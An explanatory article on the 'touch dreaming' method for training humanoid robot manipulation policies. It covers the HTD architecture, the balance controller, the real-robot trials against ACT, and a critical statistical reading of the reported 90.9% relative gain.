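# Touch dreaming: teaching humanoid robots dexterity by having them predict touch

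## What touch dreaming is and the problem it addresses

Touch dreaming is a method for training humanoid robots to handle objects with their hands. Like many robots today, the robot learns from recordings of people operating it. During training, its control software learns both to reproduce the operator's movements and to predict the forces and touch signals that the robot's hands will register over the next moments. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Texas at Arlington developed the method and tried it on five tasks: fitting a T-shaped block into a matching base, putting a book on a shelf, folding a towel, scooping cat litter and serving tea. They call the resulting software the Humanoid Transformer with Touch Dreaming (HTD).

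The work has eleven authors. The first author, Yaru Niu, and the last, Ding Zhao, are at Carnegie Mellon. The Bosch-affiliated authors are Bingqing Chen, Chen Qiu and Jonathan Francis, and H. Eric Tseng is at Arlington. An early project page, *Humanoid DreamTouch*, was online by 11 March 2026, with videos of the robot inserting the block and serving tea but no success figures. The team posted the first version of its preprint on 14 April, a second on 27 April and a third in August. In May, Nick Bild covered the system for the electronics site Hackster.io in *Do Androids Dream of Tactile Data?*. The team cites the work as a preprint and lists no conference or journal.

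### Why contact is hard for a robot

A hardcover book lying flat on a table leaves no room for fingers underneath, so most people put a hand on top, slide the book until one edge hangs over the side of the table, and grip that edge. The team's robot had to do much the same before placing the book on a shelf.

The sliding depends on quantities that a camera does not measure. Suppose the fingers press down on the cover with a force N. Friction lets them drag the book with a force of at most aN, where a is the coefficient of friction between fingers and cover. The table resists with a force of b(N + W), where W is the book's weight and b is the coefficient of friction between book and table. The book moves only if the dragging force exceeds the resistance, which requires a to be larger than b and

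N > bW / (a − b).

A half-kilogram book weighs about 5 newtons. If b is 0.3 and rubbery fingertips raise a to 0.8, pressing with just over 3 newtons is enough to move the book. With a glossier cover that lowers a to 0.4, the fingers need to press with 15 newtons, even though the two covers may look alike in a photograph. If the robot presses too lightly, its fingers slide across the book without moving it. If it slides the book too far, the book falls, because an unsupported book tips once more than half of it is past the edge.

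The hand often hides even what a camera could detect, because it covers the spot where it touches the object. Engineers call this occlusion. Lindahl (2024), describing an earlier Carnegie Mellon project on robot hands, noted that objects are often blocked from view during manipulation. Columbia Engineering describes the same problem for robots that rely on vision. Binghao Huang, who led a project there on a two-armed robot with touch sensors, said the sensors helped it handle hidden objects more reliably.

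Forces at the hand also change abruptly. The force on the fingertips is zero until they reach the cover. A hand descending at 10 centimetres a second travels a little over 3 millimetres between two frames of a 30-frame-a-second camera. If hand and book together give way by a millimetre for every 10 newtons, the force climbs from zero to more than 30 newtons between those frames. (Three millimetres is also nearly all the room for error in the block task, where the clearance is 3.5 millimetres.) The object's behaviour changes just as suddenly. The book rests, then slides, then tips, and a slight difference in pressure can shift when each change happens. Cloth adds another difficulty because it changes shape wherever the hand touches it. As late as December 2026, Mack DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, counted folding a single towel among the trickiest tasks that robots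 were beginning to master.

On a humanoid, contact also disturbs balance. An industrial arm is bolted to a floor or bench, which absorbs the force it exerts. A humanoid has only its feet to support it, so when it pushes forward on an object, the object's push back can tip it backwards. A push of 20 newtons at a height of 90 centimetres produces a turning effect of 18 newton-metres about the ankles. If a 35-kilogram robot does not lean into the push, the point where the ground supports it has to move about 5 centimetres towards the heels, which is a considerable part of the foot's length. Reaching too far can have a similar effect, as Bild points out, and a badly timed grip can shift an object and destabilise the robot.

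Loco-manipulation means handling objects while walking, squatting or shifting the whole body. According to Bild, existing systems struggle with it because they treat locomotion and manipulation as separate problems. The team's own system still partly separates them, since the legs and waist are driven by a lower-body controller that was trained separately beforehand. But HTD sends that controller commands for walking and posture alongside its commands for the arms and hands.

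### How robots learn from demonstrations

A robot's policy is the function that turns its sensor readings into its next movement. HTD is a neural network that serves as the policy. It takes in camera images, force and touch readings from the hands, and proprioception, the robot's sense of its own joint positions and movements, which comes from sensors in its joints.

The team trained HTD by behavioural cloning. A person using virtual-reality equipment steers the robot through a task many times while a computer records the sensor readings and the operator's commands at each moment. For the book task, the training set held 150 recordings, totalling about an hour. Training adjusts the network until its outputs for the recorded readings are close to the recorded commands. This avoids the need to write rules for sliding a book or to have the robot discover a technique by trial and error.

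However, the recordings cover only the situations that a competent operator got into. When the policy makes a small error, the robot ends up in a slightly unfamiliar position, where its next error is likely to be larger. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of decisions. Contact makes this problem worse, because fingers that land a centimetre from where the operator's landed may slip off the cover. If no operator ever slipped, the recordings don't show how to recover.

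One remedy is to have the policy make fewer decisions by outputting an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands, instead of a single command. Tony Zhao, Vikash Kumar, Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn introduced a method based on this idea in 2023, called Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), which they developed for a pair of inexpensive tabletop arms. In a 30-second task with 50 commands a second, a policy that chooses one command at a time makes 1,500 decisions, while one that outputs chunks of 100 commands needs only 15. ACT can also produce a new chunk at every step and average the overlapping ones, which makes the motion smoother but loses the saving in computation.

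People perform the same task in different ways, and a policy that averages two good ways may end up with a bad one. To address this, the original ACT had an additional encoder (part of a conditional variational autoencoder) that summarised the style of each demonstration in a few numbers during training. The policy received these numbers along with the sensor readings. When the robot worked on its own, the software set the style to a neutral value. The touch-dreaming team compared HTD with a version of ACT that lacked this encoder, because they found that ACT performed better without it, and this made the comparison harder for HTD.

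If the robot carries out a whole chunk of commands before the policy computes another, those commands do not respond to what the sensors register in the meantime. This is a drawback when the robot touches something, because a policy that fixes the next second of motion before the fingers make contact has to account for that contact in advance.

Both ACT and HTD use a Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. A Transformer operates on tokens, which are lists of numbers of equal length. In a language model, each token represents a word or part of a word. In HTD, some tokens carry information from the cameras, and others carry joint positions, forces or touch. The network repeatedly mixes information among the tokens, with weights that depend on their content, so a token for the index finger can incorporate information from the wrist camera's view of that finger.

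Touch data needs more preparation than the other inputs. Each of the robot's hands produces 1,062 readings from tactile sensors across the fingers and palm. At any moment, many of these sensors are likely to be idle, and the readings from the rest are noisy. An encoder, here a small neural network, compresses the readings from each finger or region of the hand into a shorter list of numbers called a tactile latent. Training determines what information the encoder keeps, so the numbers have no meanings assigned in advance. Ideally, two grips that press on the same part of a fingertip with similar force produce similar latents, even if the individual readings differ.

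### Predicting touch during training

An auxiliary training task is an extra task meant to improve a network's performance on its main task. All information passes through a shared part of the network, which feeds a separate output for each task. Training adjusts the shared part to reduce errors on the auxiliary task too, which changes the information available for the main task. This can help, but an auxiliary task that is too difficult or barely related to the main one uses up the network's capacity and changes the shared part in unhelpful ways.

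Touch dreaming is an auxiliary task of this sort. From the current sensor readings, HTD must output an action chunk and predict the hand-joint forces and tactile latents for each step of that chunk. The recordings already include what the hands sensed next, so these predictions can be checked without anyone labelling the data. Training penalises errors in the predicted touch as well as in the predicted actions. In the book example, a network that outputs a downward hand movement must also predict when the force will rise and by how much. To get that right, it has to extract from the images how far the fingertips are from the cover.

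After training, the touch predictions play no part in controlling the robot. The policy still receives current readings from the touch sensors, but only the predicted actions reach the lower-level software that moves the body. Touch dreaming therefore differs from methods in which a robot predicts the outcomes of several possible movements and carries out the most promising one. It is better understood as a training exercise that shapes the policy beforehand, though Bild's description of it as HTD's "most unusual capability" could suggest that the robot uses the predictions as it works.

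The team thinks predicting touch makes a robot more dexterous, even though the predictions themselves are never used, because it pushes the shared part of the network to represent contact. Under behavioural cloning alone, a network may be able to match the operator's commands fairly well from images and joint positions, so little in the training makes it use the touch readings. Predicting touch is much harder without them. The policy also commits to its movements in chunks, some way ahead, and the extra task makes it estimate the contacts that will occur over exactly that period. This reasoning is plausible, but a network could in principle predict touch accurately and still choose poor movements, so only trials on a robot can show whether the extra task improves what the hands do.

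The team's main result from such trials is that HTD's average success rate across the five tasks was 90.9% higher than ACT's in relative terms. A relative gain of that size could take a robot from 10% to 19%, or from 50% to 95%. PulseAugur's *Bosch, CMU AI boosts humanoid robot dexterity with touch prediction*, a machine-written news summary, omits the word "relative" and reports that success rates improved "by over 90%", which is easy to misread as near-perfect performance. HTD also differs from ACT in its network layout as well as in predicting touch, so the figure measures the combined effect of both changes.

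## The robot, its balance controller and the simulation tests

The lower-body controller turns HTD's walking and posture commands into joint angles and keeps the robot upright. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (Niu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes this controller, the robot's sensors and the system a person uses to steer the robot.

### Cameras and hands

The robot has a camera with two lenses in its head and another camera at each wrist. The head camera covers the table or floor in front of the robot. The wrist cameras show the fingers up close, which helps when the back of the hand hides an object from the head camera.

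Each hand senses contact through the force on each finger joint and through 1,062 tactile sensors on the surface of the fingers and palm, grouped into 17 patches. Each of the four fingers has 185 sensors in three patches (the tip, the top and the side facing the palm), and the thumb has 210 in four patches. The palm has a single patch of 112, about a tenth of the total.

The tactile readings show where an object touches the hand, for example at the tip of the index finger rather than along its side. If an object presses on a part of the finger that has no sensors, the tactile readings stay at zero, but the force on the joints still changes. Contact through a tool is harder to detect. When a litter scoop in the robot's hand hits the bottom of the box, nothing new touches the hand. The collision only changes how the handle presses on the fingers and how much force the joints bear.

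Niu and colleagues do not name the make of the robot or its hands. For *A Humanoid Visual-Tactile-Action Dataset for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Kwon, Oh and colleagues (2025) recorded a humanoid handling towels and sponges with the Inspire Robots RH56-DFX hand, which has 1,062 tactile sensors. A related hand, the RH56DFTP, has 17 tactile sensors and costs from about £5,500 before tax, according to *Inspire Robots*, a product page from the retailer RoboSavvy. Both sensor counts match those given by Niu and colleagues, so they very probably used an Inspire hand, though the exact version is uncertain.

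The robot's body is probably a G1, a humanoid from Unitree Robotics. The lower-body controller drives six joints in each leg and three in the waist, the same as the G1 has. Both controllers the team chose for comparison also run on the G1.

In Kwon and colleagues' recordings, each sensor returned a whole number between 0 and 4,095. Two hands produce 2,124 such numbers at every moment. The left hand kept losing its connection while Niu and colleagues filmed most of the cat-litter videos, and it failed completely soon afterwards, according to their current project page, *Humanoid Touch Dream* (2026).

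### How the lower-body controller learned to balance

The lower-body controller is a neural network that follows seven commands. Three set how fast the robot moves forwards, moves sideways and turns. The other four set the torso's height, forward tilt (pitch), sideways lean (roll) and twist (yaw). The network outputs a target angle for each of the 15 joints in the legs and waist, and the motors drive the joints towards those targets.

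The network chooses the targets using 51 values from the robot's own body. Three give how fast the pelvis is rotating, and three give the direction of gravity relative to the pelvis, which shows how far it has tilted. The other 45 are the current angle, speed and previous target of each joint. The network receives nothing from the cameras, arms or hands, so when the robot stretches out an arm, the controller can react only once the shift in weight begins to tilt the pelvis or disturb the leg joints.

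Niu and colleagues trained the controller in simulation, in two stages. They first trained a network called the teacher by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions, receives a score for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the network can change in one update, which helps prevent a single unusual batch of attempts from undoing earlier progress. Many simulated robots practised in parallel, each following randomly chosen commands.

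Most of the score comes from obeying those commands. Six terms of equal weight cover the robot's velocity, its turning rate, and the height and three angles of its torso. For height, the reward at each step is

exp(−(h − h*)² / σ²),

where h is the actual height, h* is the commanded height, and σ sets how strict the term is. A perfect match earns 1 point. An error of σ earns 0.37, and an error of 2σ earns only 0.02. Improving a moderate error therefore pays well, but improving a very large one brings almost nothing unless the robot can get close to the target.

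Other terms discourage behaviour that could damage or topple a real robot, such as sliding a foot along the ground, lifting both feet at once or jerking the joints. A fall loses the robot 200 points, about as much as it could gain in 33 steps of perfect tracking.

While the legs practised, the simulated arms replayed human movements that the team had taken from AMASS, a large collection of motion-capture recordings, and adapted to the robot's arms. These movements shifted the robot's weight, so the legs had to compensate. The team also added noise to the simulated measurements and randomly varied the physics. Engineers typically vary things like the friction of the floor and the mass of the robot's parts. No simulator matches a real robot exactly, but a controller that works on many slightly different simulated robots has a better chance of working on the real one.

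The simulator supplied the teacher with information that the real robot lacks about whether each foot was touching the ground. In the second stage, the team therefore trained a student network to reproduce the teacher's outputs without this information, using a two-step history of the body measurements instead. The speeds of the ankle and knee change abruptly when a foot lands, so even a short history can reveal the contact.

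The student learned through DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a method Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. The student controlled the simulated robot, even when it made mistakes. At every step, the teacher computed its own joint targets for the same situation, and training reduced the squared difference between the student's targets and the teacher's.

Unlike a policy trained by behavioural cloning, the student therefore gets corrections for the awkward positions that its own errors lead to. HTD learned its hand movements without such corrections. A simulated teacher can easily supply millions of them, whereas a person would have to provide each one for the hands.

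### From the operator's movements to the robot's joints

To make the robot pick up the litter scoop from the ground, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset walks the robot into position with a joystick, then bends down and reaches for the scoop. The system tracks the operator's head, wrists and hands, and converts their positions into a single frame of reference centred on the robot. Software then divides the movement into commands for the torso, the arms and the fingers.

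The software derives a lower height and a forward tilt for the torso from the operator's movements. It passes these and the velocity from the joystick to the lower-body controller, which bends the robot's hips, knees and waist.

Each arm's target is a wrist position and orientation, but the motors need joint angles. A program calculates shoulder, elbow and wrist angles that reach that target, a process called inverse kinematics.

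The fingers need a different approach because the robot's hand and the operator's hand have different proportions. If the robot copied the operator's joint angles, its thumb and index finger might not meet when the operator's do, and the scoop would slip out. The software instead looks for finger angles that reproduce the distances between the operator's fingertips. Engineers call this retargeting, and the team based its version on DexPilot, a 2020 teleoperation system.

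Niu and colleagues do not describe any device that lets the operator feel what the robot touches, so the operator presumably judges contact by eye. This may be one reason a policy can copy the operator's commands fairly well without using the touch readings.

When the robot works on its own, HTD takes the operator's place. It streams its action chunks 30 times a second to the same programs for the lower body, arms and fingers, which run 50 times a second. The lower-body controller therefore computes about five sets of joint targets for every three commands from HTD, and keeps correcting the robot's balance between commands.

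Going by Niu and colleagues' description, none of these faster programs uses the touch readings, so if the scoop begins to slip, only HTD can respond to the change in touch.

### The comparison with AMO and FALCON

Niu and colleagues tested the lower-body controller in simulation against two published alternatives. (In this comparison they call it a whole-body controller, although it drives only the legs and waist.)

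*AMO* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) starts with a program that calculates leg and waist angles for a given torso posture while keeping the robot balanced. A small network learns to reproduce these calculations, and its output guides a controller trained by reinforcement learning. *FALCON* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trains one network for the lower body and another for the arms at the same time, while the simulator applies increasing forces to the hands. In the real world, the FALCON robots pulled carts with up to 100 newtons of force. Both methods also give the leg network information about the arm joints, unlike the touch-dreaming team's controller.

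In the test, 4,096 simulated robots followed commands for 500 steps each. If a step lasts a fiftieth of a second, as on the real robot, that is more than 11 hours of movement in total. The table shows the average difference between what the robots were told to do and what they did, followed by the standard deviation. Lower numbers are better.

| Error in | Touch-dreaming team's controller | AMO | FALCON |
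|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity (m/s) | 0.142 ± 0.057 | 0.178 ± 0.064 | 0.164 ± 0.031 |
| Turning rate (degrees/s) | 10.3 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 1.8 | 10.7 ± 1.5 |
| Height (cm) | 2.8 ± 4.4 | 5.7 ± 8.1 | 13.0 ± 0.8 |
| Torso yaw (degrees) | 0.7 ± 0.3 | 8.8 ± 3.1 | 7.0 ± 0.6 |
| Torso pitch (degrees) | 2.8 ± 10.3 | 8.7 ± 7.2 | not tracked |
| Torso roll (degrees) | 0.9 ± 0.4 | 4.2 ± 2.6 | not tracked |

On these figures, the team's controller is the most accurate on everything except turning rate, where AMO's error is about 15% smaller.

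Niu and colleagues may have taken some of their figures for AMO from an earlier paper by Li and colleagues, although they state that they ran the public versions of both rivals themselves. AMO's average errors for velocity, yaw, pitch and roll match, to four decimal places, the earlier paper's results for walking robots. Both tests used 4,096 simulated robots and 500 steps, but a new run with random commands would be unlikely to reproduce four averages so exactly.

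AMO's height error does not match. Li and colleagues reported an average of 1.8 centimetres, less than a third of the 5.7 centimetres in the new comparison. By Li's figure, AMO controls height more accurately than the touch-dreaming team's controller, which had an error of 2.8 centimetres. A wider range of commanded heights might explain the difference, but it would probably have changed AMO's other errors too.

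AMO's advantage on turning rate is also doubtful. Li and colleagues published no error for turning rate, and the team's figure for AMO, 0.1540 radians a second, has the same digits as AMO's yaw error in radians. One of the two may be a copying mistake.

The controllers also have somewhat different aims. Niu and colleagues define yaw and roll as angles between the torso and the pelvis, and they rewarded their controller for matching those angles. AMO controls the orientation of the torso as a whole and sometimes bends one leg to tilt the pelvis and lean further. By the team's definition, part of that lean would count as an error.

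FALCON's column has gaps because it accepts no commands for pitch or roll. Its height error is large, at 13 centimetres, but has a standard deviation of only 0.8 centimetres. Poor control would usually produce a more variable error. The error might instead arise because FALCON controls the height of the pelvis, while the team measured the height of the torso.

When Li and colleagues removed the guidance network from AMO, its height error while walking rose from 1.8 to 12.5 centimetres. They concluded that a controller without this guidance barely learns to follow height commands. The touch-dreaming team's controller has no such guidance but kept the error to 2.8 centimetres, so reinforcement learning with suitable rewards can apparently solve much of the height-control problem.

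### Large errors and the limits of stable movement

Some errors are large even though the averages are small. For pitch, the team's controller has an average error of 2.8 degrees but a standard deviation of 10.3 degrees. Since the errors cannot be negative, most of them must be small and a few very large. A controller that tracked pitch perfectly 93% of the time and was off by 41 degrees the other 7% would produce about the same figures.

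Niu and colleagues attribute the spread to a few conflicting commands, such as a steep forward tilt at a low height. In these cases the controller may sacrifice accuracy to keep the robot stable. The shape of the reward could also contribute, because reducing a very large error barely increases the reward. But a robot may well need to crouch and bend forwards at once to pick something up from the floor, and the cat-litter task begins with the robot squatting to reach a scoop on the ground.

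The team also measured how far the simulated robot could move before it became unstable, fell or stopped following the command. They changed one command at a time and left the others at their normal values, so the tests did not establish which combinations are safe. The torso remained stable at heights from 33 to 80 centimetres. It could tilt 53 degrees backwards and 81 degrees forwards, and twist 86 degrees one way and 77 degrees the other.

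Sideways lean was the most restricted, at 22 degrees to one side and 20 to the other. If the shoulder is 40 centimetres above the waist joint, a 20-degree lean moves it only about 14 centimetres sideways. To reach further, the robot has to twist and bend forwards, or take a step.

Li and colleagues reported that AMO could lean 27 degrees to each side. They also tested a controller that turned and tilted the torso using only the waist motors, and it leaned 20 degrees to one side and 18 to the other. The touch-dreaming team's controller has a similar limit, probably because its reward for roll depends on the angle between torso and pelvis. Tilting the pelvis along with the torso does not change that angle, so training did little to reward using the legs for a wider lean.

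### What balance tests reveal about handling objects

Tests like these show whether the torso follows the policy's commands, which matters for handling objects because the arms are attached to the torso. If the torso tilts 2.8 degrees too far and the hand is half a metre from the hip, the hand will be about 2.4 centimetres out of place unless the arm compensates. A yaw error of 0.7 degrees moves a hand at that distance by about 6 millimetres, nearly twice the clearance in the block task.

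Some of these errors are easy to correct. If the torso always settles two centimetres too low, the operator sees that the hand is too low and raises it, and HTD can learn the same correction from the recordings. Swaying is harder to correct, because the hand may have moved again by the time a correction takes effect. The team's averages do not distinguish a constant offset from a sway. They also cover a wide range of commands, whereas fitting a block into its base mostly requires the robot to stand still, which is easier. AMO's velocity error was 0.18 metres a second for walking robots and 0.05 for standing ones.

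The simulated robots in the comparison handled no objects, so nothing pushed back on their hands. The arm movements used in training shift the robot's weight but do not expose it to resistance from a table or a jammed block.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by applying forces to the hands of simulated robots. Under moderate forces, a version of FALCON trained without hand forces had about twice the velocity error of the version trained with them. A controller that is accurate in free movement may therefore not be accurate when the hands are under load. Niu and colleagues report no comparable test, so the evidence that their controller copes with such forces has to come from the real robot.

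Good balance also leaves much of the handling problem unsolved. Li and colleagues trained an ACT policy on 50 demonstrations and used it with AMO to make a real G1 pick up a bottle and throw it into a bin. The robot picked up the bottle in 7 of 10 attempts with images from both lenses of its head camera, and in 4 of 10 with an image from only one lens. With both images but action chunks half as long, it succeeded in 5 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rule out chance, but any real difference must have come from the policy, because the balance controller was the same throughout.

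The lower-body controller carries out walking and posture commands from both HTD and ACT. A better controller could raise the success rates of both policies, but it does not by itself explain why HTD did better than ACT.

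## Real-robot trials against policies without touch prediction

The team tested HTD on the real robot against two versions of ACT, neither of which predicts touch. Each policy attempted each of the five tasks 20 times, for 300 trials in all.

### The five tasks

In the block task, the robot picks up a T-shaped block from a table and fits it into a matching fixed base. The clearance is only 3.5 millimetres, so the block's angle matters as well as its position. If the bar of the T were 10 centimetres long, a 2-degree twist would use up the entire clearance. The block is therefore likely to catch on the rim at first, and the robot then has to correct the block's position or angle while it is touching the base.

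In the book task, the robot slides the book over the table's edge to get a grip on it, then turns it and puts it on a shelf. Towel folding takes several steps, and a crooked first fold makes the next one harder. In the cat-litter task, the robot squats to pick up a scoop from the ground, uses it to take 3D-printed litter out of a box, and tips the litter into a bin. In tea serving, the robot walks to a bar, picks up two cups of tea, carries them to a nearby table, stops, and sets both down.

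The team changed the starting conditions from trial to trial and recorded a different number of demonstrations for each task:

| Task | What varied between trials | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the block | Where the block lay on the table | 193 |
| Shelving a book | Which of two books it was, and where it lay | 150 |
| Folding a towel | Where the towel lay, and which of three ways it was folded at the start | 141 |
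| Scooping cat litter | How the litter was spread, where the bin stood to the right of the box, and where the scoop lay near the box's left edge, in one of two poses | 153 |
| Serving tea | Where the two cups stood on the bar | 72 |

Tea serving had about half as many demonstrations as the next smallest set, although it combines walking with the use of both arms.

The objects varied little. If the operators divided their recordings evenly, each book appeared in about 75 demonstrations and each starting fold of the towel in 47. The trials therefore measured how reliably a policy repeats a practised task when the objects start in slightly different places. A robot that shelves two familiar books might still struggle with a paperback, which bends when pushed.

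The team measured both success rate and task score. The success rate counts only trials in which the robot completed the whole task. The task score also gives partial credit, so a robot that picks up both cups but never leaves the bar gets some points even though the trial counts as a failure.

### The two ACT policies

One ACT policy received camera images and proprioception, and the other also received hand-joint forces and tactile readings. The team calls both "decoder-only", which probably means only that they left out ACT's additional encoder for the style of each demonstration. ACT uses "decoder" for the entire part that turns sensor readings into actions, and that part contains its own Transformer encoder, so the term probably doesn't mean what it does for language models such as GPT.

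Giving ACT touch readings as input, without training it to predict them, did not consistently improve its performance. ACT with touch outperformed ACT without it on only some of the tasks, whether measured by success rate or task score.

One possible reason is that the network picks up accidental patterns, which is easy when the two hands add 2,124 tactile readings at every moment and the training set for a task holds at most 193 demonstrations. Another is that it applies a real pattern too broadly. In the demonstrations, pressure on the fingertips usually coincides with the operator keeping the hand closed. A policy that learns to keep its grip whenever it senses pressure may hold on to a cup that it should put down.

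HTD outperformed both ACT policies on all five tasks in success rate and task score. The team highlights the large gains on the block, towel and cat-litter tasks. On the block task, it credits HTD with better alignment and better corrections after contact. It describes the towel result as an advantage in long tasks with soft materials, and attributes the cat-litter result to the difficulty of using a tool while squatting.

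The gain on the book task was smaller. This is surprising if touch prediction caused the improvement, because sliding a book depends heavily on friction and pressure. The team suggests that the task is easier to do by sight and that the book's starting position varied less. Pressing somewhat too hard may also do little harm to a hardcover book, so a policy might succeed without judging the force precisely.

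### What the 90.9% means

The team reports that HTD's average success rate was 30.0 percentage points higher than ACT's, and that this was a relative gain of about 90.9%. Together, the two numbers reveal the averages. If A is ACT's average success rate, then

30.0 / A = 0.909, so A = 33.0%.

HTD averaged 63.0%, completing 63 of its 100 trials, with 20 trials per task. The ACT results used for comparison include 33 completed trials out of 100.

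HTD failed in 37 of 100 trials, which is 45% fewer failures than the previous 67. This is the same result as the 90.9% increase in successes, but it sounds much more modest because the 30 additional successes are compared with 67 failures instead of 33 successes.

The 90.9% relative gain also compares two averages, so it does not apply to any particular task. On average, HTD completed six more trials per task than ACT. That lead would be a 300% gain on a task where ACT completed 2 trials, but a 50% gain on one where ACT completed 12.

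Success rates can exaggerate differences in skill when a task has several steps. If a task has four steps and the robot is equally likely to complete each one, it has to complete each step about 76% of the time to finish the whole task 33% of the time. To finish 63% of the time, it has to complete each step about 89% of the time. An improvement of 13 points per step therefore nearly doubles the success rate.

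HTD's gain in task score is smaller, at 17.9 points, or 31.1% relative to ACT. These figures imply average scores of about 57.6% for ACT and 75.5% for HTD.

Combining the two measures gives a rough estimate of how far the robot got when it failed. If a completed trial earns the full score of 100%, HTD's 63 completed trials account for 63 points of its 75.5-point average. The other 12.5 points come from its 37 failed trials, which therefore averaged about 34% of the full score. ACT's 67 failed trials account for 24.6 points, an average of about 37%. On this estimate, HTD scored higher because it finished the task more often, and it got no further than ACT in the trials it failed.

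### How the team chose the ACT results

The trials included two ACT policies, but the 90.9% compares HTD with a single average. The August revision of the preprint clarifies that this average uses the better ACT policy's result on each task, chosen separately for success rate and task score.

Choosing the better of the two ACT policies' results for each task favours ACT. For example, if one policy completes 8 trials of the first task and 4 of the second, and the other completes 5 and 7, each has a total of 12, but the better results add up to 15.

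Part of the advantage of choosing the better ACT result on each task comes from luck. If both ACT policies had a true success rate of one third on every task, choosing the better of two 20-trial results would raise the average by about 6 points. Each ACT policy must have averaged 33% or lower, so HTD led each by at least 30 points.

The revised wording, "over the stronger baseline for each task", is still easy to misread as a 90.9% improvement by HTD on every task, because "for each task" describes only how the team chose the baseline.

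### How much could be chance

A policy that succeeds half the time in the long run may complete more or fewer than 10 of 20 trials. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of long-run success rates that fit a result reasonably well. Wilson's method, a common way to calculate this interval, gives about 53% to 72% for HTD's 63 successes in 100 trials and about 25% to 43% for ACT's 33.

The intervals do not overlap, so luck in the trials is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If both policies were equally good, a 30-point gap would appear in fewer than one in 10,000 such comparisons.

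The size of the gain is much less certain. Newcombe's method, which combines two Wilson intervals, gives a range of about 16 to 42 percentage points for the difference. A similar calculation for the relative gain gives about 39% to 162%. One more ACT success would have lowered the relative gain to 85%, and one fewer would have raised it to 97%, so "nearly double" would be a fairer description than a percentage with a decimal place.

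Results for individual tasks are even less certain. Ten successes in 20 trials are compatible with long-run success rates from about 30% to 70%. If, close to their averages, HTD succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and ACT in 7, the ranges would be about 43% to 82% for HTD and 18% to 57% for ACT, which overlap considerably. The smaller gain on the book task could therefore easily be due to chance, as could much of the apparent difference between tasks with large and small gains.

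HTD came first on all five tasks, which is stronger evidence. If the three policies were equally good, that would happen only about once in 243 experiments, ignoring ties.

These calculations cover only the luck of individual trials. Training also involves chance, because a neural network starts from random weights and processes the recordings in random order. Twenty trials of one trained network don't show how much the success rate would change with another training run on the same design and data. If the team trained a separate policy for each task, as the separate sets of demonstrations suggest, winning on all five tasks also makes a lucky training run a less likely explanation. Training each policy several times would test this more directly.

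The intervals also don't account for the choice of the five tasks. The researchers who designed HTD chose them, presumably because touch would matter in them. The difference might have been smaller on tasks such as picking up a bottle or opening a door.

The team's project page mentions the robot's failing left hand in connection with the cat-litter videos, but it is unclear whether the fault also affected the 20 scored trials of each policy. If the team tested one policy before the hand deteriorated and another afterwards, part of the difference between their results would reflect the hardware. Alternating between policies would spread the effect more evenly across them.

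The videos suggest that HTD can cope with an unreliable hand at least sometimes, although a policy that uses touch readings might be expected to fail when they drop out. Project pages usually show selected successful runs, so the videos do not establish how often HTD copes.

### Differences besides touch prediction

The main weakness of the 90.9% as evidence for touch dreaming is that HTD's network layout also differs from ACT's.

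Tea serving is the clearest example. ACT often picked up both cups but then failed to turn and move the body properly. HTD was much more reliable. When the robot starts to turn, it has already gripped the cups, and the rest of the task is mostly walking.

The team attributes this result to how HTD produces walking commands. ACT outputs a single list of numbers for the whole body, while HTD divides its output into groups, such as wrist positions, torso posture, walking velocity and hand movements. Each group has its own tokens and its own small output network, which the team calls an action expert.

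Suppose a policy outputs 12 numbers for the two wrists, 12 for the hands, 4 for the torso and 3 for walking. If training weights all 31 equally, walking accounts for about a tenth of the penalty for errors. A policy that copies the arm movements well but doesn't walk when it should would receive only a small penalty in training, even though it would fail the task completely.

HTD's training adds up a separate penalty for each group of action numbers. If each penalty is an average over its group, walking counts for a quarter of the total penalty on actions instead of a tenth. Training would then put more weight on getting the walking right, even without touch prediction.

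Touch prediction might still have contributed, because a network that has learned to predict forces in the hands may be better at recognising when the robot has a secure grip on both cups and should start walking. However, the ACT policy with touch inputs received the same kind of information, and the team does not offer this explanation.

If tea serving contributed an average share of HTD's lead, about 6 of the 30 additional successes came from a task where the team mainly credits the network layout. The cat-litter result is similarly ambiguous. The task involves contact through a tool, but the robot must also squat and reach, so separate outputs for the torso and arms could have helped there too.

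HTD also processes its inputs differently. It condenses each camera's images and each type of body reading into a fixed number of tokens, and it encodes each finger's touch readings separately. These differences may make touch information easier to use, so even the comparison with the ACT policy that receives touch readings does not isolate the effect of predicting touch.

One could separate these effects by adding touch prediction to ACT and removing it from HTD. If ACT improved and HTD got worse, the benefit would probably come from the prediction. If neither changed much, the network layout would be the better explanation. The five-task trials included neither version, so they cannot separate the two effects.

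The team also did not compare HTD with any other policy that predicts touch, although other groups had already developed some. The trials therefore show that HTD outperformed a well-known method from 2023 on this robot, but not whether the team's way of predicting touch is better than the alternatives or whether HTD would also outperform a more recent policy that doesn't use touch.

### How the result was reported

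Bild correctly describes the 90.9% as a relative improvement over ACT. PulseAugur's summary doesn't mention ACT, so readers cannot tell what the robot improved on. It also links the gain to the robot's ability to predict touch and force, "allowing for more precise object manipulation", as if the robot used its predictions while working.

In the introduction to one of the articles behind that summary, Scarlett Evans, writing for the trade publication AI Business, attributes the 90.9% to touch dreaming. This overstates what the experiment showed, because the 90.9% is the result for HTD as a whole.

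The team's wording may have encouraged this reading. In the caption to its results chart, the team concludes that "touch dreaming is more effective than using touch as input alone". In the accompanying text, it more carefully attributes the advantage over ACT to the full HTD framework.

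## What other groups found when robots used or predicted touch

Robots were learning from touch and using it to make predictions well before touch dreaming. In 2018, Roberto Calandra and colleagues put tactile sensors on a two-fingered gripper and recorded about 6,450 attempts to grasp objects. They used these attempts to train a neural network to predict from camera images and touch readings whether a given adjustment of the grip would succeed. The robot then compared several adjustments and carried out the most promising one.

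In 2020, Michelle Lee and colleagues trained a network on recordings of a robot arm. One of the training tasks was to predict whether the arm's next movement would bring it into contact with something. The robot then learned peg insertion by reinforcement learning, using the network's internal representation of the camera and force-sensor data but not its contact predictions.

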